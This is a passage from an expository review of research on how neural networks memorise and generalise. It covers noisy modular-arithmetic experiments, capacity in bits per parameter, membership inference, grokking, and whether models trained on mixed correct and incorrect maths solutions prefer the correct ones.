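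Du and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the mentor from the activations, then removed the directions the probes used until they could no longer do so. This lowered the probability of the correct answer to new questions, as expected, and also that of memorised wrong answers, though by less. The network therefore uses the mentor partly as a cue for recalling the wrong answer. Du and colleagues did not run this test on addition, where the evidence shows only that the correct computation continues alongside the memorised answer.

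In the addition network, Du and colleagues found how individual neurons change when the network memorises a wrong answer. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. The neuron's activity on this sum fell from 2.07 before the network memorised the wrong answer to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to most other sums hardly changed. When they replaced the activity of the neurons in the later layers with values from before memorisation, the network stopped giving most of the wrong answers and still got new sums right.

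Here the same neurons handle both the rule and the exceptions, so pruning whole neurons would damage both. This overlap may be partly due to the low level of noise. Du and colleagues corrupted at most 10% of the answers, and a few small distortions in existing neurons may be enough to store that many exceptions.

### A hidden rule under 80% noise

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, corrupted a much larger share of the training answers, up to 80%. They also used modular addition and two-layer networks, but with a modulus of 113 and ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They trained the networks on half the table with the cross-entropy loss.

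At this level of noise, using the rule would cut the storage a network needs by less than 10%. Memorising all 6,384 training answers would take about 43,500 bits, and with the rule, the exceptions alone would still take about 39,400 bits.

The trained networks did badly on new sums. Liu and Lu suspected that the networks had learned the rule anyway, but that the memorised answers masked it. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the output weights, kept only that frequency in the output weights and both sets of input weights, and deleted everything else. The filtered network got almost all new sums right. A network built from the deleted parts still reproduced many of the wrong answers from the training data and did poorly on new sums.

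The filter forces every neuron to be a wave, but that isn't enough to add numbers, so the filter alone could not have produced the rule. Addition also requires the starting points of the two input waves to add up to the starting point of the output wave. The filter takes these starting points from the trained weights, and Liu and Lu found that they roughly matched the known solution. In networks trained on subtraction, one input wave's starting point was subtracted from the other's instead. So the networks had learned the rule, although Liu and Lu could extract it only because they knew what it would look like.

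Pruning whole neurons worked much less well than the filter, even when Liu and Lu used the same ratio as Doshi and colleagues. It did improve accuracy on new sums, mostly when there was little noise. Filtering only the neurons that survived pruning was also worse than filtering the full network. A neuron in these networks typically carries part of the rule and part of the noise, so the clean split in the earlier experiment may be partly due to its squared neurons and squared-error loss, as well as its lower noise.

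Liu and Lu also tried a version of the filter on a transformer. They kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer.

| | Correct training answers | Wrong training answers reproduced | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

The filter helps here too, but the separation is far from complete, and Liu and Lu call the result preliminary.

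Their other main claim is that networks fit wrong answers slightly earlier than correct ones at the very start of training. They attribute this to updating the network on the whole training set at once, which can give each example in the smaller, noisy group a stronger push. To show that the effect is not limited to arithmetic, they trained a network on images of handwritten digits, 5% of which had the wrong label. After the first update, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones.

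A network that had memorised nothing would produce the same figures. If it gives the true digit 2.86% of the time, it gives one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time. A wrong label picked at random from those nine would match its answer about 10.8% of the time (97.14/9). The image experiment therefore doesn't support the claim. A visible gap in the arithmetic experiments is harder to attribute to chance, because with 113 possible answers, a random wrong label would match the network's answer less than 1% of the time.

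Experiments on images give better evidence that a network can contain more correct information than its output shows. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly shuffled labels. For each layer, they summarised the activations for each label as a subspace, then assigned each new image to the label whose subspace was closest in angle. With one exception, at least one layer of every network gave significantly better predictions than the network's own output, even though the subspaces were built using the shuffled labels. Some of the improvement may come from the method, since summarising many images tends to average out random mistakes.

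### A theory of rules and facts

These experiments show that one network can learn both a rule and its exceptions, but not what makes this possible. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed a case simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule sets the label for most inputs, but a share $\varepsilon$ of them have labels chosen by coin flip, which they call facts.

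To the learner, the facts are the same as label noise. Only the scoring differs, because a good learner must both apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels. This scoring makes sense for a language model, which should know both how to form the past tense of "jump" and that the past tense of "go" is "went".

A linear learner cannot do both well. If it follows the rule, it gets about half the facts wrong, and fitting the facts pulls it away from the rule. Farné and colleagues compared it with kernel regression, which makes predictions by measuring how similar an input is to each training example. In their setting, the similarity function is equivalent to

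$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is 1 for two identical inputs and about $1/\sqrt d$ in size for two unrelated ones. With $d=10{,}000$, unrelated inputs have a $\rho$ of about 0.01 and a $\rho^2$ of about 0.0001. The first term lets every example have a small influence on the others, and over thousands of examples these influences add up to the rule. The second term almost disappears between different examples but has its full strength between an example and itself. It works like a private store for that example's label.

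Farné and colleagues also included a penalty on large weights, $\lambda$, which acts like weight decay. For a learner that minimises squared error, the best penalty for learning the rule satisfies

$$\mu_\star^2+\lambda=c\,\mu_1^2,\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1.$$

If $\mu_\star^2$ alone is already larger than $c\,\mu_1^2$, the best penalty is zero.

In the formula, the penalty and the private store can substitute for each other. Both stop random labels from distorting the rule, and how well the learner learns the rule depends on their total. But only the private store lets the learner recall the facts. If the store is too small, the learner needs a positive penalty to learn the rule well, and it forgets some facts. If the store is too large, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. At exactly the right size, the learner recalls every fact and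 learns the rule as well as this kind of learner can, without any penalty.

The right size of $\mu_\star^2$ relative to $\mu_1^2$ depends on the share of facts. It should be about 0.94 times $\mu_1^2$ when 10% of the labels are random, and about 2.7 times when 35% are. In one example with 10% facts, the best error on new inputs was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for an ideal learner that knows how the data were generated. With more data, the relative gap grows because the ideal learner's error shrinks much faster. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match the ideal learner and still recall the facts.

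The theory fits the main pattern in the arithmetic experiments, where increasing the weight decay made networks forget the exceptions before the rule. It doesn't explain how those networks learned the rule, because a kernel's features are fixed in advance and the arithmetic networks had to learn the waves during training.

Farné and colleagues studied a related problem using photographs. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave images of cars random labels. In a four-layer network that learned its own features, the output weights that best distinguished new cats from dogs also gave the correct random label for every car. This problem is easier than arithmetic with wrong answers because all the exceptions were cars, whereas a corrupted sum looks like any other sum.

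### What random errors leave out

The wrong answers in all these experiments were random. A network has to store each one separately, whereas one rule covers all the correct answers, so even a slight preference for compact solutions favours the rule. Random errors are also spread across many different answers. In the training data with 80% noise, a given sum had a 20% chance of appearing with its correct answer and only a 0.7% chance of appearing with any particular wrong one.

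A small experiment by Liu and Lu shows that the pattern of the errors affects whether a network can memorise them. They built a network that has to give the same answer to $a+b$ and $b+a$. It could not memorise all the random errors, because the two orders usually had different wrong answers. When Liu and Lu gave both orders the same wrong answer, a large enough network memorised all the errors.

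People's mistakes are often much more structured than random errors. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 27 + 15 is 32 and that 48 + 36 is 74. These answers follow a rule that is about as short as the correct one and applies equally well to new sums. Du and colleagues excluded mistakes like this by changing every digit. Networks' ability to ignore or contain random errors is therefore weak evidence of what they would learn from errors that follow a consistent rule.

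## How many bits of its training data a model stores

Memorisation is easy to detect when the training answers are random, but harder to detect in ordinary text. A common test is to give a language model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Producing the rest doesn't prove that the model stored the passage, since a model that can add will complete "27 + 15 =" correctly whether or not that sum was in its training data. The test can also miss memorisation, because a model may have stored enough about a passage to predict it unusually well but not enough to reproduce it.

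In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring memorisation in bits. They split the information a model contains about a passage into generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such passages, and unintended memorisation, which is information about that particular passage. They then used the measure to estimate how much a model can store.

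### Code lengths and a reference model

A model that gives a passage $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, which is also the training loss in bits, summed over the passage. The more information a model stores about a passage, the shorter the code.

Part of the saving comes from knowing the language, which would help with any passage. To separate this part, Morris and colleagues use a reference model that stands in for the true process behind the data. If the reference gives the passage probability $r(x)$, then

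$$\text{unintended memorisation}\approx\underbrace{-\log_2 r(x)}_{\text{reference alone}}-\underbrace{\big(-\log_2\max\{p(x),r(x)\}\big)}_{\text{better of the two models}}$$

The result is zero when the trained model predicts the passage no better than the reference does. The rest of the bits the trained model saves, compared with a code that uses no model, count as generalisation. The formal definition uses the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the passage. Nobody can compute that length in general, so code lengths serve as an estimate.

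*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to strings simple enough to work through by hand. Each string has six tokens from a vocabulary of 60, so a code that doesn't use the grammar needs $6\log_2 60\approx 35.4$ bits. Only two million strings are grammatical, so a code that uses the grammar needs $\log_2 2{,}000{,}000\approx 20.9$ bits. Suppose a trained model encodes one of its training strings in 5 bits. The grammar accounts for 14.5 of the 30.4 bits saved, and the other 15.9 must be information about that string.

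Nobody knows the true process that generates web text, so the measured split between memorisation and generalisation depends on how good the reference model is. A weak reference model makes ordinary knowledge of English look like memorisation, while one that has memorised a passage hides the memorisation of that passage in the model being tested.

### Storing random strings

The reference is no longer a problem when the data contains nothing to generalise. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Learning one string doesn't help a model predict another, so any bits it saves in encoding these strings come from memorisation.

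Morris and colleagues trained transformers of the same type as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on larger and larger sets of these strings. With few strings, a model stored nearly all of them. As the number grew, the total stored levelled off, so the model stored fewer bits per string. They take this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters (its adjustable weights) levelled off at 23.9 million bits, or about 3.5 bits per parameter, which equals the content of about 34,000 strings.

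Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision therefore added only 9%, so most of the extra bits in each weight store no information about the training data. Morris and colleagues summarise the result as about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Their largest model has 1.5 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes, while its weights take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The 675 megabytes is an extrapolation, because the largest models trained on random strings had only about 20 million parameters, roughly 75 times fewer.

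### When the text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token passages of web text, with duplicates removed. Models trained on small datasets again memorised as much as they could. Once the dataset held more information than a model could store, unintended memorisation fell and the model began to generalise. As the training text grew, loss on new text rose and then fell, a pattern called double descent. It began to fall at about the point where the information in the training text exceeded the model's capacity.

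Their explanation is that a model with no room to store passages separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common. This is plausible and resembles the arithmetic case, where learning the rule halved the storage a network needed. They call the change "grokking", which is confusing because each point on the curve is a different model trained on a different amount of text, not a later stage in training one network.

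They also tried the common test of memorisation, which gives a model the start of a passage and checks the continuation. Models trained on small datasets could recite their training passages. Models trained on large datasets could still complete some of theirs, but they completed passages they had never seen almost as often, so these successes are not good evidence of memorisation.

### Telling whether a passage was in the training data

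Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training set. It matters in disputes over copyright and privacy, and for checking whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions. The simplest method classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold.

Morris and colleagues found that this method's success depends on the dataset's size relative to the model's capacity. They measure success with the F1 score, which combines the share of training passages the method finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. They fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 for small datasets towards 0.5 for very large ones, then tested its predictions on two larger models.

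| Parameters | Training passages | Predicted F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The curve does well at both ends, but any curve that runs from 1 to 0.5 would do fairly well there. The middle is a harder test, and there the curve's predictions were too high by 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. If half the passages tested come from the training data, an F1 of 0.66 is slightly lower than the 0.67 a program would score by answering "yes" every time.

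The predicted score drops to 0.55 when each model has trained on about seven tokens per parameter. Current language models usually train on at least a hundred, so the law implies that this method would do no better than chance on a typical passage from their training data.

### What an average hides

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have stored most of that text. But a model needn't divide its capacity evenly across the text, and storing a few thousand passages word for word would hardly change the average.

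In one experiment, all but three of the 20 passages that a model had memorised most contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which was rare in the data. The model could produce the whole of one Japanese passage from its first token, even though the training set contained about 260,000 passages. What a model learns from the rest of the data does little to help it predict unusual text, so it has to store that text to predict it well.

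Repetition also affects memorisation, and Morris and colleagues removed it by deleting duplicates. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) inserted chosen passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. How well the models memorised an inserted text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the dataset. A low average therefore shouldn't much reassure someone whose address appears on many web pages, and a failed membership test on typical passages doesn't rule out memorisation of a repeated one.

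### Other measurements of capacity

The 3.6-bit estimate comes from one family of models. The version of *How much can language models memorize?* presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 still reports this estimate, but other researchers have obtained lower ones.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They searched for the smallest network that could learn every fact in a set, and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the figure of about 2 bits that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found with invented biographies.

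Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including the one by Morris and colleagues, trained and tuned their models too little to reach full capacity. If that were the main difference, Basareh and colleagues should have found a figure higher than 3.6, but theirs is lower. The task probably explains more, because they required a network to get every fact right, whereas the plateau on random strings also includes partial information about strings that a model can't recite.

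They also dispute that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In their experiments, the width of the network (the number of values in each activation vector) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This result excludes the embedding table, which stores a vector for every token. They gave each person or place its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts and eventually held 99% of the parameters.

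Another of their experiments shows why the table matters. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary to a 48th of its size by using fewer names and more relations. The width needed rose from 6 to 45. If every parameter is counted, their figures imply about 2.2 bits per parameter for the largest vocabulary and 1.8 for the smallest. Storage per parameter changed far less than the width, which fits a roughly fixed capacity per parameter quite well.

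*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye followed the method of Morris and colleagues with small two-layer transformers and random labels, but trained with dropout and strong weight decay. A lower capacity is expected, since strong weight decay made the arithmetic networks in the previous section forget their wrong answers. Bits per parameter evidently depend on the task and the training as well as the architecture.

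None of these studies measured the capacity of a large model. The closest evidence comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which Li (2026) asked 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters about facts of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. This suggests that parameter count still limits how many facts even the largest models know. But larger models are often trained on more text too, and accuracy doesn't convert into bits. Li takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work without testing it.

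### How large a model must be to grok

A network with room to memorise a dataset won't necessarily memorise it first. Song and Ye tested this with modular division, where $a/b$ is the number that gives $a$ when multiplied by $b$. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of each division table, ten times per size.

With a modulus of 107, the training half contains 5,671 problems, and storing random answers to them would take about 38,400 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network with about 49,000 parameters should have enough room. Yet with about 137,000 parameters, at least one of the ten runs learned to solve new problems with no delay after fitting the training set.

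Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes. They measured how many epochs (passes through the training data) a network needed to learn division well enough to solve 99% of new problems. Separately, they measured how many it needed to fit 99% of a random dataset with the same information content. The second number depended mostly on $f$, the share of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill:

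$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

A network needs about 37 epochs to memorise the data if the data would fill 10% of its capacity, and about 3,100 if the data would fill half. Larger networks also learn division faster, but size speeds this up less than it speeds up memorisation. As a result, networks fall into three size ranges. The smallest learn neither the training problems nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learn the rule before they have had time to memorise the problems. Still larger ones grok, meaning that they memorise the problems first and learn the rule later.

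Across ten moduli from 97 to 139, the model size at which memorisation became the faster process closely tracked the size at which all ten runs showed grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking consistently began at a smaller size than predicted, with about 32% fewer parameters. The predicted size also depends on how training accuracy is measured. Song and Ye measured it with dropout on. Measuring it with dropout off made the measured memorisation times 2 to 14 times shorter.

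They also used their fitted curves to make a prediction beyond their original data. Larger moduli mean more problems to memorise, and the curves implied that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would grok in every run. This cutoff was too low, since they found networks that grokked in every run at moduli of 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, however, they found no such network at any size they tried. These results are good support for the general idea, but they come from one kind of arithmetic, and the prediction needs recalibrating for each training set-up.

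These results complicate Morris and colleagues' explanation that models trained on web text begin to generalise when they run out of memory. The division networks often generalised with plenty of memory left, because they learned the rule faster than they memorised the answers. A short rule that covers every example may be easier to find than the many loose regularities of web text, but nobody has yet compared how long models take to learn regularities and to memorise examples in ordinary language.

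## Training on both correct and incorrect solutions

The arithmetic experiments used random wrong answers, so they don't show what a network learns from mistakes that follow a consistent rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training transformers on maths problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The latest version of this single-author preprint withdraws the main claims of the first version, which relied on a common scoring method that can make a model seem to prefer correct answers when it has no preference.

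### Random errors and consistent errors

The main dataset has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each solved step by step in English. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15.

In the version with random errors, a program replaces one step with a plausible but wrong result, so the solution might end with 2x + 11. In the version with consistent errors, every problem of a given type uses the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5. In both versions, correct and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike.

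A model that fits this data perfectly assigns half its probability to the correct solution and half to the incorrect one. Krestnikov wanted to know whether real models assign more than half to the correct solution.

### Why the correct answer wins pairwise comparisons

The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, and counts how often the correct one scores higher. Suppose half the training solutions are correct, the errors take 12 equally common forms, and the model can't predict which form a problem will get. If it only copies the frequencies in its training data, it gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/12, or about 0.04, to each wrong one. The correct solution then scores higher in every comparison, even though the model gives wrong solutions half the total probability.

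Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error program could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The null value of this share is 0.5 no matter how many forms the errors take, because the model in the example gives the 12 wrong solutions 0.5 in total. In the real dataset, each problem had 4 to 35 possible errors, with an average of 12. The table shows averages over four training runs.

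| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Consistent errors: share | Consistent errors: share when solutions have equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
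| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With 86 million parameters and random errors, the correct solution's share is 59.0%, 9 points above the null value. Pairwise accuracy is 87.4%, which looks like an advantage of 37 points. For the smaller models, the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether the models prefer correct solutions at all.

The smaller models can have low shares without preferring wrong solutions, because a model that can't do the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong answers, and the share counts all of them. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related dataset with no errors. The largest model gave the correct solution a share of 99.7%, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%. Weak arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since the model with 12 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 93.2% when trained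 on the error-free data and only 31.6% when trained on the contradictory data.

### How solid the 59% is

A second dataset, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, gave almost the same result. The share was 57.6% with 12 million parameters and 59.4% with 86 million. On a third and much larger dataset, Krestnikov tested the models on problems they had not seen, and the model with 86 million parameters scored 45.5%. Only models with a newer architecture and 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored clearly above half, between 54.5% and 56.8%. A model with the older architecture and 413 million parameters scored 51.2%, so architecture may matter as well as size.

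The share can also be too high, because it leaves out wrong solutions that the error program could not have produced. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct solution, 35% to errors the program could produce and 15% to other wrong solutions. The share is 0.5/0.85, or 58.8%, although wrong solutions get half the probability. Testing models trained without errors can't rule this out, because those models had no wrong solutions to learn from. Krestnikov acknowledges that this check doesn't exclude a bias in models trained on contradictory data, and suggests recording absolute probabilities in a future run of a related experiment. Recording them here would show whether the correct solution gets more than half the probability.

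A preference this small would barely raise the training loss. If correct and wrong solutions are equally common, the choice between them adds at least 1 bit per problem to the loss. A model that assigns 59% probability to the correct kind adds 1.024 bits, while one that assigns it 90% adds 1.74 bits. A small preference could therefore easily come from the architecture or from incomplete training.

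### A false rule that applies every time

The result for consistent errors is firmer because each problem has only one possible wrong solution, so no wrong solutions have to be added together or left out. The models showed no preference for the correct solution at any size. Their shares for the correct solution are slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. The first version of the preprint interpreted these low shares as a real preference for the false rules. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also stayed within one percentage point of 50%.

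Krestnikov found the same with ordinary text. A program consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

When the program replaced each name at random instead, the models preferred the original in about 70% of pairs. This number means little, because a model that only copied frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every pair. The share isn't a useful measure here either, because even paragraphs with a single name to replace had about 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained only on unaltered text gave the original a share of 5.6%.

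When errors are consistent, models mostly prefer the rule that most of the training solutions use. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. But when each problem appeared with one correct solution and four random errors, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a share of 36.1%, compared with a null value of 20%.

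Random errors split probability among many wrong answers, which inflates pairwise accuracy but also helps when a model writes out its own solutions. A model that always picks the most likely continuation can give the correct answer even if that answer has only half the probability, as long as different errors divide the other half. Among models with 86 million parameters, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and those trained on consistent errors solved 35.5%. Scattered mistakes in the training data therefore harm the output less than the same number of consistent ones, whether or not the model otherwise prefers correct solutions.

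### Compression as an explanation

In the first version of the preprint, Krestnikov attributed the apparent preference to compression. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of a dataset minimises the combined length of the model and the encoded data. The correct rule is short, while a model has to store random errors one by one, so Krestnikov expected models to favour correct solutions more strongly as the false system became harder to describe.

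Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In one, the errors came from several false rules, and a program picked one rule at random for each problem. The smallest model's pairwise accuracy rose from 47.0% with one rule to 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten. But more rules mean more possible errors for each problem. When the correct solution was compared with all of these errors together, its share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

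The other experiment used a single false rule of adjustable length. The rule adds one of $L$ stored numbers to the product $a\cdot b$, chosen by the remainder when $a$ is divided by $L$. With $L=4$, for example, 7 × 8 uses the number stored for remainder 3. If that number is 6, the rule gives 56 + 6 = 62. A larger $L$ makes the rule longer without changing the type of calculation.

| Share of the correct solution, 86 million parameters | $L=1$ | $L=4$ | $L=16$ | $L=64$ |
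|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the one error in the data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Against all errors the rule could produce | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The top row rises as predicted, but only because a model that hasn't learned the stored numbers spreads its probability over several of them. The bottom row doesn't rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that the preference grows with the length of the false system, that consistent errors score below chance, and that the preference for correct solutions appears at every model size.

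The column for $L=1$ is the one exception to the result on consistent errors, so the experiments don't show that every such error goes uncorrected. With a single stored number, the false rule is consistent and allows only one possible error, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. The rule changes only the first multiplication in a problem and leaves the later steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. This false rule may be harder to learn than the correct one because a model has to work out $a\cdot b$ before it can add anything, whereas it can follow the false rule for brackets without first doing the correct expansion.

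Compression was also a weak argument in theory. Half the solutions in the data are wrong, and the shortest code for two equally common alternatives gives each a probability of one half. An ideal compressor would learn the correct rule, because that saves space, but even it would give wrong solutions a total probability of one half.

### When the model can predict the error

A later experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error a problem would get. The wrong answer was again a product plus a stored number. In one version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten stored numbers to add, a rule that a model can learn. In others, the choice depended on the sum of two or three last digits and was much harder to learn. Except for the consistent rule, which has only one possible error per problem, Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share against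 the same set of about 17.5 possible errors per problem. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters on new problems.

| How the data choose the error | Share against all possible errors | Share against the one error chosen |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from the full set | 54.9% | not applicable |
| By all the numbers in the problem, from the full set | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| By three digits, from ten stored numbers | 48.8% | 91.6% |
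| By two digits, from ten stored numbers | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| By one digit, from ten stored numbers | 43.4% | 65.1% |
| One consistent rule | 49.9% | not applicable |

Krestnikov concludes that the predictability of errors matters and length does not, because the share falls from 5 points above the null value to 7 points below it when the model can learn which error to expect. The pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

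A share of 43.4% could mean that the model prefers the false answer or only that it is less sure of the correct one. Krestnikov says the saved results can't separate these explanations. The correct solution still has 65.1% against the one error chosen for the problem. The datasets also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the arithmetic.

The middle rows are also hard to reconcile with the idea that unpredictable errors give the correct solution an advantage. The last column shows how well a model has learned to predict the error. It would be about 50% for a model that predicted the error exactly, and about 91% for one that could not predict which of the ten stored numbers would come up. The models that needed two or three digits scored 88.6% and 91.6%, so they had learned almost nothing about which number to expect. If unpredictable errors favored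 the correct solution, its share in these rows should have been about 55%, as it was with random errors, but it was about 49%.

Drawing the errors from ten stored numbers instead of the full set may explain this. With fewer errors to learn, a model might assign less probability to wrong answers that the error program can't produce, which would remove the upward bias described earlier. Krestnikov also treats the rows with ten stored numbers as the properly matched comparison. In those rows, making the error predictable lowers the share from about 49% to 43%, only half the headline effect.

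### Simpler and more complex Markov chains

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) give better evidence for a preference for simple explanations in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, where the data fit both simple and complex ones. They trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes whose next item depends only on the last few. The next item depends on the last item in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. The transition probabilities were new for every sequence, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

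Any order-1 chain can be written as an order-3 chain in which the two older items have no effect. A model given an order-1 sequence could therefore predict the next item from what followed each combination of three items or from what followed each single item. Deora and colleagues trained transformers on both kinds of chain and found that the transformers used single items for order-1 sequences and combinations of three for order-3 sequences.

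An ideal statistical learner would do the same. For a long sequence $X$ of $T$ items drawn from $V$ symbols, the probability of the sequence under chains of order $s$ is approximately

$$\log p(X\mid s)\approx \text{fit}-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of probabilities the learner has to estimate. With three symbols and 300 items, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If the sequence came from an order-1 chain, both orders fit it about equally well, so the smaller penalty favours order 1. If it came from an order-3 chain, order 3's advantage in fit grows in proportion to the length of the sequence and eventually outweighs its larger penalty.

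A transformer must see simple sequences in training to learn to prefer simple explanations. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, the models kept using combinations of three items even on order-1 sequences. The preference seems to be learned from training data in which some sequences have simple explanations and others don't, rather than built into the transformer.

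They also gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, short lists of binary digits with an answer for each. In some prompts, the answers fit two rules, copying the first digit and taking the majority of three other digits. GPT-4 mostly followed the simpler rule on a new list where the two disagreed. The test was small, with 50 prompts per setting, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what mix of simple and complex patterns GPT-4 learned from.

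The compression argument still fails despite these results, because Krestnikov's data resolve the question that the Markov sequences leave open. If half the solutions to a problem are wrong, a preference for simplicity can't remove the wrong half. It could help only if something else in the text indicated which rule applied, since a model could then keep both rules and apply the indicated one.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model could come to make this choice. In the paper's setting, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so tracking whether a text has been truthful so far helps predict the rest. A one-layer transformer trained on such data developed a linear direction in its activations that separated true statements from false ones. Krestnikov's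 problems lack this kind of clue, because a problem does not indicate whether a correct or a wrong solution will follow. Real text often contains such clues, so his models may have had a harder task in this respect than models trained on the web.

### Formal style as a sign of reliability

One clue of this kind is writing style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two contradictory biographies, in different styles. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on equal numbers of texts with each version, then checked which version the model gave a higher probability. Facts from newspaper-style texts got the higher probability 63.9% of the time against facts from novel-style texts, and 60.7% of the time against facts from social media posts. Facts from correctly spelled texts got it 59.5% of the time against facts from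 misspelled ones. The pairwise test is fair here because each side has exactly one version of the facts.

Li and colleagues suggested that models learn to give more weight to texts whose features usually signal agreement with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed some biographies to invented newspapers and varied how often other texts supported each newspaper. The model came to favour the newspapers with more support, even when no other text supported one newspaper's account of a person over another's. This tendency is useful, but it depends on how well a source agrees with other texts, so the model would favour a popular falsehood just as readily as a truth.

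### Documents that label their own claims as false

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents that plainly warned a claim was false often learned the claim anyway, even though such a warning should be a much stronger clue than style.

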